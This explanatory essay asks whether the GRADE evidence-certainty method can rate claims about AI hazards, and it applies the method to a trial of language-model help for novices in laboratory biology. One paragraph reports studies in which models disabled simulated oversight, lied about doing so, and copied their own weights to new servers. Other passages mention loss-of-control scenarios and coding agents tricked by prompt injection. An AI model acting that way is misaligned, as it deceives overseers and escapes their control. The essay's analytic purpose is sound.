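# GRADE and AI hazard claims: can a scale for measured intervention effects rate claims about future systems?

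## What does a GRADE rating say, and how is it reached?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method for rating how certain the evidence is about the effects of a treatment or other health intervention and how strongly to recommend it. It began in 2000 as an informal collaboration to fix shortcomings in the grading systems then used in health care. More than 120 organizations from over 20 countries now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. They include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews, which are studies that search for and summarize all the research on a question.

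GRADE's guidance grew with its membership. After 20 years of separate papers, some of it was out of date and much of it was hard to find. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for starting again from the essentials. The result was Core GRADE, a series of seven articles in the BMJ. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) describes the series as covering the comparison of alternative care options and recommendations for individual patients. People who assess AI hazards must also state how far their evidence supports their conclusions, but many of those conclusions concern systems that nobody has built yet, which raises the question of whether such a method suits AI.

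### The question and the four levels

Raters first write a question that specifies the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). For example, do corticosteroids (intervention), compared with no corticosteroids (comparison), reduce deaths (outcome) among patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital (population)? They then gather all the relevant studies and rate them as one body of evidence.

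Each outcome receives its own rating, so a single set of trials can yield several. For example, nine trials with 28,088 patients compared longer with shorter courses of two anti-clotting drugs after a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, was placed in a coronary artery. Per 1,000 patients a year, the longer course led to about 8 fewer heart attacks, 6 more serious bleeds and 2 more deaths. Results were consistent across the trials for deaths but inconsistent for heart attacks, so raters can be more certain of the effect on deaths.

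The rating takes one of four levels. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, pair each level with a form of words for patients and clinicians:

| Certainty | Wording for a benefit large enough to matter |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain about whether the treatment has a benefit |

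### Certainty of what?

GRADE's early definition referred to confidence that the estimates of an effect "are correct", or adequate to support a decision. Many readers took this to mean confidence in the point estimate, the single best figure from the studies. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced that reading. Under this official GRADE guidance, raters state how certain they are that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range.

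Their main example is a hypothetical review of randomized trials of a drug that prevents major strokes. The pooled result is an absolute reduction of 1.3%, or 13 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients. Its 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies after allowing for chance, runs from 0.6% to 2.0%. Suppose first that the drug is safe, convenient and fairly cheap, so that even a 0.5% reduction would justify using it. The whole interval lies above this 0.5% threshold, so if the trials have no other serious weakness, the certainty that the effect exceeds the threshold is high.

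Suppose that the drug also causes heart attacks in an extra 0.5% of patients. Doctors would then want a larger stroke reduction, say at least 1%. The point estimate of 1.3% is above that threshold, but the interval extends down to 0.6%, so the true effect could fall short. Certainty drops to moderate because the claim has changed, even though the trials and their results are the same. Someone who wanted a reduction of at least 3% could conclude with high certainty that the drug's effect is smaller than that, since the interval ends at 2.0%.

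Thresholds also depend on a country's wealth. Hultcrantz and colleagues consider ticagrelor, a drug that may prevent one death a year among a hundred typical patients who have had a heart attack. In a rich country, a mortality reduction of less than 1% may justify buying it, and certainty that the drug meets that threshold may be high. In a poor country, where the same money could do more good elsewhere, the threshold may be 10% or higher. The same evidence may then give low certainty that the drug is worth its cost, or even high certainty that it is not.

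The choice of threshold depends on the purpose of the rating. A panel writing a clinical guideline sets the threshold for each outcome by weighing all the critical benefits and harms against each other. Systematic reviewers usually lack the mandate to make such value judgements, so they may instead rate their certainty that an effect is, for example, small or moderate. Core GRADE offers a simpler choice between two thresholds, the null (no effect) and the minimal important difference (the smallest change that patients perceive as important).

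The choice of threshold can change the rating. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Raters have no reason to lower certainty for imprecision if they ask only whether the drugs reduce deaths, or if they set the minimal important difference at 5 deaths per 1,000. If they set it at 10, they must lower certainty. Anyone who publishes a rating should therefore state the threshold. Hultcrantz and colleagues extend that advice to questions of diagnosis and prognosis, where there may be no treatment effect to measure.

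### Where a rating starts

Randomized trials start at high certainty. Chance decides who receives the treatment, so the groups should differ in little else. Observational studies, which GRADE papers also call non-randomized studies of interventions, start at low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain the gap by residual confounding: patients who receive a treatment may differ from those who do not in ways that affect the outcome and that statistical adjustment fails to remove. A study that follows only treated patients, with no comparison group, almost always ends at very low. (GRADE has separate guidance for the output of mathematical models.)

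Harms that only the treatment could plausibly have caused are an exception. One study used administrative records to count hospital admissions for bleeding or a perforated bowel within 30 days of an outpatient colonoscopy. Among more than 97,000 people, it found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000. Such events hardly ever happen spontaneously in a given month, so researchers can assume a rate close to zero among people who had no colonoscopy, without measuring it. Guyatt and colleagues accept a well-conducted study of this kind as high-certainty evidence.

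### Five reasons to lower it

From the starting level, raters work through GRADE's domains, which are the reasons to lower or raise a rating. Five of the domains can lower it, usually by one level for a serious problem and by as many as two for a very serious one.

Risk of bias concerns flaws in how investigators designed or ran the studies. Patients may know which treatment they are receiving, or many may drop out. In a review of ways to get young children to eat more vegetables, 10 of the 15 trials had a high risk of bias and carried 69% of the statistical weight, so the reviewers lowered the rating. Flawed trials do not always lower it. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in the better trials and by 4.4 days in the weaker ones. The better trials carried most of the weight, so the reviewers relied on them alone and left the rating unchanged.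 A bias that would have pushed the result the other way also gives no reason to doubt the finding.

Reviewers must judge how many flaws make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues cite one review with a threshold of one flawed item, another with two out of seven and a third with three out of eight. They doubt that anyone will establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces an actual bias.

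Inconsistency means unexplained variation between studies' results. In the stent trials, estimates of the relative risk of a heart attack ranged from 0.49, roughly a halving, to 1.08, a slight increase, and Hultcrantz and colleagues treat that spread as serious. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, advise reviewers to write down in advance a few hypotheses about what might cause such differences, for example the patients' age or the dose. If one of them credibly explains the spread, reviewers present and rate the subgroups separately. Raters do not lower certainty for inconsistency when there is only one study.

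Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies available to answer it. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody treatments for covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant became dominant, and in the laboratory the antibodies neutralized its changed spike protein much less well. Nobody had tested the treatments in patients with omicron. The quality of the old trials had not changed, but they now offered only very indirect evidence about current patients.

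Devices raise a similar difficulty. Continuous glucose monitors for diabetes have changed so quickly that guideline authors have had to either discard studies of obsolete models or keep them and lower the certainty rating. Ordinary differences between patients matter less. A drug's relative effect is usually much the same in men and women, or in people with mild and severe disease, so raters seldom lower certainty because a trial's patients differ in such ways from those in the question.

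The most common reason to lower certainty by two levels for indirectness is a surrogate outcome, which investigators measure in place of an outcome patients care about. For example, patients with end-stage kidney disease are at risk of fractures, but early trials of treatments for their disturbed mineral metabolism reported blood calcium and phosphate. Guyatt and colleagues would lower certainty about fractures by two levels on that evidence. They would consider one level enough if the trials had measured bone density, which may predict fractures better. The size of the reduction depends on how likely a change in the surrogate is to bring a change in the real outcome.

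Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance, and raters judge it by checking whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold. A comparison of lower with standard doses of corticosteroids in vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, found 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 with the lower dose, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, Guyatt and colleagues lower the rating by two levels. They are also wary of very large effects from small trials, even when the interval does not cross the threshold, because later studies often fail to reproduce them. In that case they compare the total number of patients with the number a single well-planned trial would need.

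Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Researchers compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the published record. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if their results were positive. Reviewers rarely have such records, so they look for warning signs, such as a set of small trials all funded by manufacturers, and record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

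Reductions for separate problems add up. Six randomized trials, with 458 patients in all, compared surgery with a catheter procedure for a narrowed mitral valve in the heart. The reviewers wanted to know about long-term symptoms of heart failure, but the trials had measured only the area of the valve. The evidence started at high because the trials were randomized. It lost one level because valve area was a surrogate for symptoms, one for imprecision and one for inconsistency, and finished at very low.

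### Three reasons to raise it

Observational evidence can also move up from low if the studies have no other serious weakness. The most common reason is a large effect. Guyatt and colleagues consider adding one level when a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels when it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. Hidden differences between groups can easily produce a small association but are unlikely to produce one that large. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which is enough for one level. Some effects, such as that of insulin on diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, are so plain that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile.

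The second ground is a dose-response gradient, meaning that more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. After prostate surgery, each additional gray (the unit of radiation dose) of salvage radiotherapy went with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But gradients can mislead. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the higher their risk of pancreatic cancer. It later became clear that heavy smokers drank more coffee and that smoking was the cause.

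The third reason is confounding that works against the finding. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, yet those patients die less often than healthier patients who don't take it. The treated patients' worse health should have made the drug look less effective, so its true benefit is probably larger than the observed one. Core GRADE keeps only the other two reasons, but the GRADE Working Group still includes this one among the eight domains that anyone claiming to use GRADE must consider. The group also discourages "modified GRADE approaches" because GRADE was meant to end the confusion caused by many competing scales.

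Ratings still require judgment. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) report in the *GRADE Handbook* that raters with suitable training reach reliable assessments, but they expect some legitimate disagreement. They claim that the method makes the reasons for a rating explicit, so that others can dispute them.

### Certainty, likelihood and the strength of a recommendation

A GRADE rating describes how certain the evidence is, not how likely an event or effect is. The colonoscopy study gives high-certainty evidence about a harm that affects fewer than one patient in a thousand. In the vasculitis comparison, the best estimate is that the lower dose saves lives, but the rating is low because the trials are also compatible with it increasing deaths.

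GRADE's vocabulary makes it easy to mistake a certainty rating for a probability. The standard wording for moderate certainty contains the word "likely", and certainty that an effect exceeds a threshold sounds much like a probability that it does. But *Core GRADE 2* gives no percentages with its wording, so a reader cannot turn "moderate" into 70% or any other figure. Hultcrantz and colleagues mention Bayesian statistics as an alternative that would let raters calculate such a probability, but leave it aside because guideline developers seldom use it.

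The strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement from the quality of the evidence, though older grading systems often combined the two. A recommendation is for or against an option, and either strong or conditional (also called weak). Under *Core GRADE 7*, the last article of the 2025 series, by Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, a panel recommends an option strongly when its desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditionally when the balance is less clear. Panels consider the certainty of the evidence and what patients value, and may also consider cost and feasibility.

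For some inoperable lung cancers, high-certainty evidence from randomized trials shows that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months on average but also adds harm and burden. Some patients would accept that trade-off and others would not, so Schünemann and colleagues think a panel may reasonably make only a weak recommendation, even when the trials are good. They also allow for a strong recommendation based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

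## What do AI risk assessments claim, and where does GRADE not fit?

GRADE was designed for questions about the effects of treatments. Assessments of AI risk also answer quite different kinds of questions, as two international documents from 2026 show. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published before December 2025 on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can perform many different tasks. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) followed in July. The UN General Assembly established the 40-member panel that wrote it in 2025, and the panel's first comprehensive report is expected in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

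### Six kinds of claim

Some claims report the measured effect of an existing system on people. The United Nations panel gives the example of a randomized trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot improved their practice results by 48% relative to students without AI, and those who used a tutoring version that gave guided hints improved by 127%. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed when the researchers later tested them. This trial fits easily into a GRADE question, with secondary school students as the population, a chatbot as the intervention, practice without AI as the comparison, and later test performance as the outcome.

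Other claims give a system's score on a capability test. According to the UN panel, the best models now answer around 95% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science test, up from 36% in 2023. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce known software vulnerabilities, the best result rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. These scores measure test performance, but readers usually want to know what the systems can do in ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues caution that 90% accuracy on a programming test does not imply that a model can build a working application.

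An existence claim is a claim that something can happen at all. The UN panel reports that an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. One sound demonstration is enough, without a control group or a confidence interval, to establish that a model can find a serious flaw that people had missed for decades.

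Showing that a system cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can. A model's performance depends heavily on the prompts and examples that testers choose, so a failed attempt may only mean that they chose poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That result is also consistent with the models providing no help.

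A frequency claim is about how often something happens under stated conditions, and it needs a sample. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The UN panel reports harmful responses in 9% of interactions when people use chatbots for mental health. Readers can't interpret either percentage without knowing which models the researchers tested and what people asked them, and the panel does not give these details for its 9%. The panel also reports that attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. This figure is a maximum, so it does not indicate how often the attacks succeed against a typical agent.

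Readers can easily mistake a claim that a behaviour can occur for a claim about how often it occurs. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to new servers. These experiments show that models can behave this way in such a set-up, but they do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use, where Bengio and colleagues add that current systems do not consistently show the relevant capabilities.

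Trend claims extrapolate from past measurements. By late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes about 80% of the time. The task length that agents can complete at a given success rate, called the time horizon, had doubled roughly every seven months. If the trend continued, agents would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months. Starting from 30 minutes, four years of doubling every seven months gives about 58 hours, or a week and a half of work, while doubling every four months gives 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. Even if the past measurements were perfect, the forecast would depend on which rate held and whether the doubling continued at all.

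Finally, some claims describe failures of systems that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. They judge that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities to cause this. A future system would need those capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Some experts consider even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Loss of control in this sense has never happened, so researchers cannot have measured how often anything leads to it.

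A single hazard can involve several of these claims at once. On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report that the best models approach or exceed expert scores on a range of relevant tests. They also report that controlled studies suggest AI gives people substantially more help than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. Another claim is an existence claim, that researchers used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not humans. It remains hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back. These claims need separate certainty ratings, just as GRADE raters would rate heart attacks and bleeding separately.

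### How the two reports express confidence

Bengio and colleagues do not define a confidence scale in their introduction or in their sections on capabilities, reliability, loss of control and the labour market. Instead, they describe the evidence in ordinary words, such as "robust" for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks from future capabilities, they say the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They introduce a list of what current systems can and cannot do with the words "most experts agree", but do not say how many experts agree.

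AI risk assessments sometimes borrow numbers from forecasters. One pilot study asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and skilled generalist forecasters gave it 8%. Elsewhere the assessments give no numbers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) supplied four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a standstill to AI systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe all four as plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely.

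This vocabulary mixes likelihood with certainty. When Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, they describe the probability of an event. "Robust" describes the evidence. "Plausible" could mean that a scenario has a fair chance of coming true, or only that nobody has strong enough evidence to rule it out.

The UN panel does not define a scale in the body of its report either. Its members affirm a broad consensus, but none has to endorse every point, and readers cannot tell which findings divided them. The closest thing to a rating is a list of seven areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effect of AI on jobs, the malicious use of biological and chemical technology, and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The panel offers these areas as examples, so it may be just as unsure about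 topics it does not list, such as loss of control.

The two documents are hard to compare without defined terms. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July, the UN panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency. The panel may have had stronger evidence by then, or only chosen stronger words. Readers could better judge such a difference in reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its terms for confidence and likelihood.

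Both documents agree on one difficulty, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues warn that if governments act early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN panel warns that it may be too late to make the important decisions by the time the evidence exists.

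The two groups give several reasons for the delay. Developers hold much of the relevant information and do not publish it, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Tests also become less useful as models improve. The panel notes that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends tests of systems carrying out tasks in changing environments, methods for examining the inside of models, and continued measurement after release. All of these would produce evidence sooner, but rating that evidence would still involve claims about events that nobody has observed.

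### The mismatch argument

The case against using GRADE for such claims can be set out in six steps:

1. To use GRADE, raters need a question that names an intervention and a comparison.
2. They need an outcome that somebody has measured.
3. The thing under study must be stable enough for past results to apply to it.
4. Many claims about AI hazards lack one or more of these elements.
5. When an element is missing, raters either cannot frame the question, and so have nothing to rate, or must keep lowering the rating until it reaches very low.
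6. GRADE therefore gives these claims either no rating or the same rating, however good or bad the evidence is.

The six kinds of claim differ in what they lack:

| Kind of claim | Intervention and comparison? | Measured outcome? | Stable object of study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect on people | Yes | Yes | Only the version tested |
| Capability score | No | Yes, on the test's tasks | Only the version tested |
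| Existence claim | Usually not | Yes, at least once | Only the version tested |
| Frequency claim | No | Yes, in a sample | Only the version tested |
| Trend carried forward | No | Past values only | No |
| Failure in systems not yet built | No | No | No, since the system does not exist |

Existence claims show most clearly how GRADE could mislead. A rater who treated the OpenBSD discovery as a study with one case and no comparison group would almost certainly rate the evidence very low. Yet the evidence that a model can find such a flaw is about as strong as evidence can be. A fault in the demonstration could undermine it, for example if the flaw were not real or if a person had pointed the model to it. Sample size and variation between studies, which raters usually consider under GRADE, do not bear on the claim.

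Raters can sometimes supply the missing elements by changing the question. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. After it began using advanced models to look for bugs, it fixed 423 in April 2026, according to the UN panel. This example has an intervention (the models), a comparison (the earlier months) and a count of bugs fixed. GRADE raters would treat it as observational evidence of a very large effect. But the new question is how much the models speed up bug discovery at one organisation that wanted to find bugs. Someone worried about attackers would still need to know whether criminals could get similar results and how quickly defenders would install the fixes.

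Rewording a claim about a trend or a system not yet built cannot supply the measured outcome that a GRADE rating requires. A rater could ask whether training future systems one way rather than another would reduce the risk of losing control of them. That question has the right form for GRADE, but researchers could not yet have run the study.

### GRADE without an intervention

The most direct reply to the mismatch argument is that its first step is out of date, because GRADE now covers more than interventions. *Judging the quality of evidence in reviews of prognostic factor research* describes how GRADE began with interventions and was then formally adapted for diagnostic research, which includes studies of how accurately a test detects a disease. Goldsmith and colleagues later proposed using GRADE for prognosis, the likely course of a condition. Iorio and colleagues published GRADE guidance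 on prognosis in 2015. The 2017 definition of certainty by Hultcrantz and colleagues also covers such questions.

*Opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, a plan for a review of drug trials, defines high certainty as being very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* is a plan for a review of a score that doctors use for emergency patients with a possible heart attack. It defines high certainty in nearly the same way, but with "true prognosis" in place of "true effect". The reviewers want to know how well the score predicts what will happen to patients, so they do not need a treatment to evaluate.

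Reviewers have also used GRADE to rate plain frequencies. *Hypertension in older adults in Africa* pools studies of how common high blood pressure is, with no intervention or comparison. The review adapts the GRADE principles for prognosis and rates confidence that the pooled estimate is close to the true figure for the population. In the same way, raters could ask how certain they are that a named AI model gives harmful answers to between 10% and 25% of medical questions from a defined group of users. They could also treat a capability score as an estimate of a success rate, provided that they limit the claim to tasks like those in the test.

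Harmful exposures are another case. *The impact of using cannabis during pregnancy on the infant and mother* treats cannabis use as a prognostic factor, a characteristic associated with better or worse outcomes. Following guidance from the GRADE Working Group, the review starts observational studies at high certainty, whereas they would start at low certainty for the effect of an intervention. The starting points differ because observational studies can show reliably that users of a drug have worse outcomes without showing that the drug is the cause.

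The same choice would arise with AI companions, apps that offer conversation and emotional support. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of people who use these apps show patterns of increased loneliness. Evidence for that association could start at high certainty. Evidence that the apps make people lonelier would start at low certainty unless it came from randomized trials, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion. If a risk assessment reported only "high certainty", readers might take the association as proof that the apps cause loneliness.

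These extensions also show that a claim without an intervention can be rated above very low. *The prognostic value of the pan-immune-inflammation value in cancer patients* examines whether a measure of inflammation predicts survival in people receiving a type of immunotherapy. After adjustment for other factors, the pooled hazard ratio for death across 15 study groups was 2.31 (95% confidence interval 2.02 to 2.65), which means the death rate was a little more than twice as high in one group as in the other. The reviewers rated this evidence moderate. They rated the unadjusted survival results low and the results for the return or progression of the cancer very low, so the scale separated stronger from weaker evidence.

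However, reviews do not agree on the rating at which such evidence should start. The cannabis review started at high. The hypertension review started at moderate for prevalence studies, although it noted that long-term prognostic studies start at high. The cancer review's ratings imply that it started at low and added a level for a large association. Two teams could therefore find the same faults in the same AI frequency study and publish ratings two levels apart. Anyone adapting GRADE to AI would first have to set a starting level for each kind of claim.

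So the extensions refute the first step of the argument, that raters need an intervention and a comparison. They also weaken the fifth step for frequency claims and capability scores, because raters can now put these into a form that GRADE accepts. They help less with existence claims, because a prognostic rating still concerns how close an estimate is to the true value, and one demonstration gives no estimate of how often something happens.

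GRADE is harder to apply when the object of study changes, but it can still rate the evidence by lowering the rating for indirectness, as with the covid-19 antibodies. A study of harmful answers from last year's chatbot would count as indirect evidence about this year's, and raters would have to judge how much had changed. They might struggle to repeat this judgment often enough, since a new model may arrive before reviewers have finished assessing the old one.

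The need for a measured outcome is harder to meet. Like claims about AI trends and systems not yet built, a prognosis concerns the future, but it relies on earlier patients with the same condition, whom researchers followed until they recovered, relapsed or died. There is no comparable group of earlier AI transitions. The nearest substitute is the history of other technologies, and the OECD scenarios in Bengio and colleagues' report include a historical parallel for each possible path.

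The histories of other technologies support different forecasts for AI. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after a golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. Even accurate measurements of these trends do not show which one AI will follow.

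## What does GRADE say about a trial of AI assistance?

The mismatch argument is weakest for claims about the measured effect of an existing system on people. One such claim, relevant to biological weapons, is that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that building a virus requires. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial fits the PICO format easily. The population is people with almost no laboratory experience, the intervention is access to language models and the internet, the comparison is access to the internet alone, and the outcome is success at a set of laboratory tasks.

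### The trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked without human guidance and could each attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

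The trial had five tasks, none of which involved a virus that causes disease. The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and the production of a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first percentage divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

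Other results favoured the language models. The group with access to them had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and all but one were reached by more members of this group than of the other. Few members of the group finished, however. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Rating the trial

Hong and colleagues did not use GRADE. The rating below applies Core GRADE's rules to their published figures, and another rater could reasonably disagree with some steps.

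Raters first choose a threshold. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how much help to novices would be meaningful, so any choice is open to dispute. Suppose raters choose a doubling of the proportion of novices who complete the core tasks. Under Core GRADE, as Guyatt and colleagues explain, raters decide which claim to assess by looking at which side of the threshold the point estimate falls on. The estimated ratio of 0.79 is well below 2, so they assess the claim that mid-2025 models less than doubled novices' success rate. Because the evidence comes from a randomized trial, its certainty rating starts at high.

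Risk of bias gives little reason to lower the rating. Staff could not see the list of random assignments, and the people who assessed participants' samples did not know which group each sample came from. Participants did know their own group, which is unavoidable when the intervention is a chatbot, but both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. Twenty-five people, split almost evenly between the groups, left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as failures, and excluding them gave a risk ratio of 0.80.

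The researchers also lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial ended, which deserves more suspicion. The original standard had proved unrealistic with the materials they supplied. They made the change before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either one.

Inconsistency does not apply to a single trial. A full GRADE review would also include earlier hands-on studies, but these would add little. Hong and colleagues describe them as rare, and as very short or limited to ten or fewer people.

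Publication bias is harder to judge. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published a result that few experts had expected, which counts in their favour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the funding, and one of its representatives sat on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. In Core GRADE, the warning sign is a set of small trials with commercial funding. This is a single registered trial, so "undetected" seems the right entry, although reviewers would also have to ask whether AI companies hold unpublished trials of their own.

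The trial is direct evidence for the target claim because it studied the models, tasks and kind of people that the claim covers. It would be much less direct evidence about whether AI helps people make biological weapons, because the researchers provided a working laboratory and materials, and participants did separate tasks without having to combine them into a complete project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also says that interpreting the result for biosecurity requires judgments about factors the trial did not cover.

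*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured a less direct outcome. The study gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval lies above a doubling, so the result is precise enough. But for a claim about laboratory work, answering questions is a surrogate outcome, like blood calcium in a study of fractures. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that success at answering questions predicts success in the laboratory, so a rater could fairly lower certainty by two levels.

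The laboratory trial's serious weakness is imprecision. Its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting novices' success to about a quarter and also with more than doubling it. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the language model group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had expected many more successes. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and skilled generalist forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, but if the true rate without models is 6.6%, it would have needed about 350 in each to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

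These figures justify lowering the rating by two levels, to low, one because the interval crosses the threshold and another because there were so few successes. In GRADE's wording, the proportion of novices who complete the core tasks *may* less than double with access to mid-2025 models. A more lenient rater might lower the rating by only one level, to moderate, because most of the interval lies below a doubling.

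### Does "no significant difference" mean no effect?

Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in the main outcome (P = 0.759). If language models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The result is therefore unsurprising if the models have no effect, but it would also be fairly unsurprising if they had a moderate one. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed without language models, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

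According to Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025), GRADE raters assessing a claim of "little or no effect" must lower the rating for imprecision unless the entire confidence interval lies within the range they consider little or no effect. If that range runs from a halving to a doubling, the trial's interval extends past both ends, so certainty that language models made little or no difference is also low.

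The trial does provide better evidence against a very large effect. With language models, 14 fewer people per 1,000 succeeded, with an interval from 99 fewer to 69 more. A doubling would mean 66 more successes per 1,000, which is just inside the interval. A co-author of the trial, in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. That is 150 more successes per 1,000, well outside the interval. A rater might still take off one level because there were so few successes, which would leave moderate certainty that the effect was smaller than 15 percentage points. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly interprets the result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect".

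Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate at a typical similar task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The upper limit happens to match the one for the core tasks, and the interval again includes both no effect and a doubling. Pooling the tasks uses more of the data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks. The 85.5% also depends on the model's assumptions, and it does not replace a rating of the evidence.

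Cell culture needs a separate rating. With language models, 53 of 77 people succeeded at it (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 (55.3%) without. A success rate above 50% can't double, so raters need a different threshold. The risk ratio is 1.25, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.62. If raters ask only whether language models helped at all, they can justify lowering the rating by one level, to moderate, because the interval just includes no effect. Mid-2025 language models therefore *likely* helped novices with cell culture, although the same trial gives only low certainty about the whole core sequence.

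### How quickly does a measured effect age?

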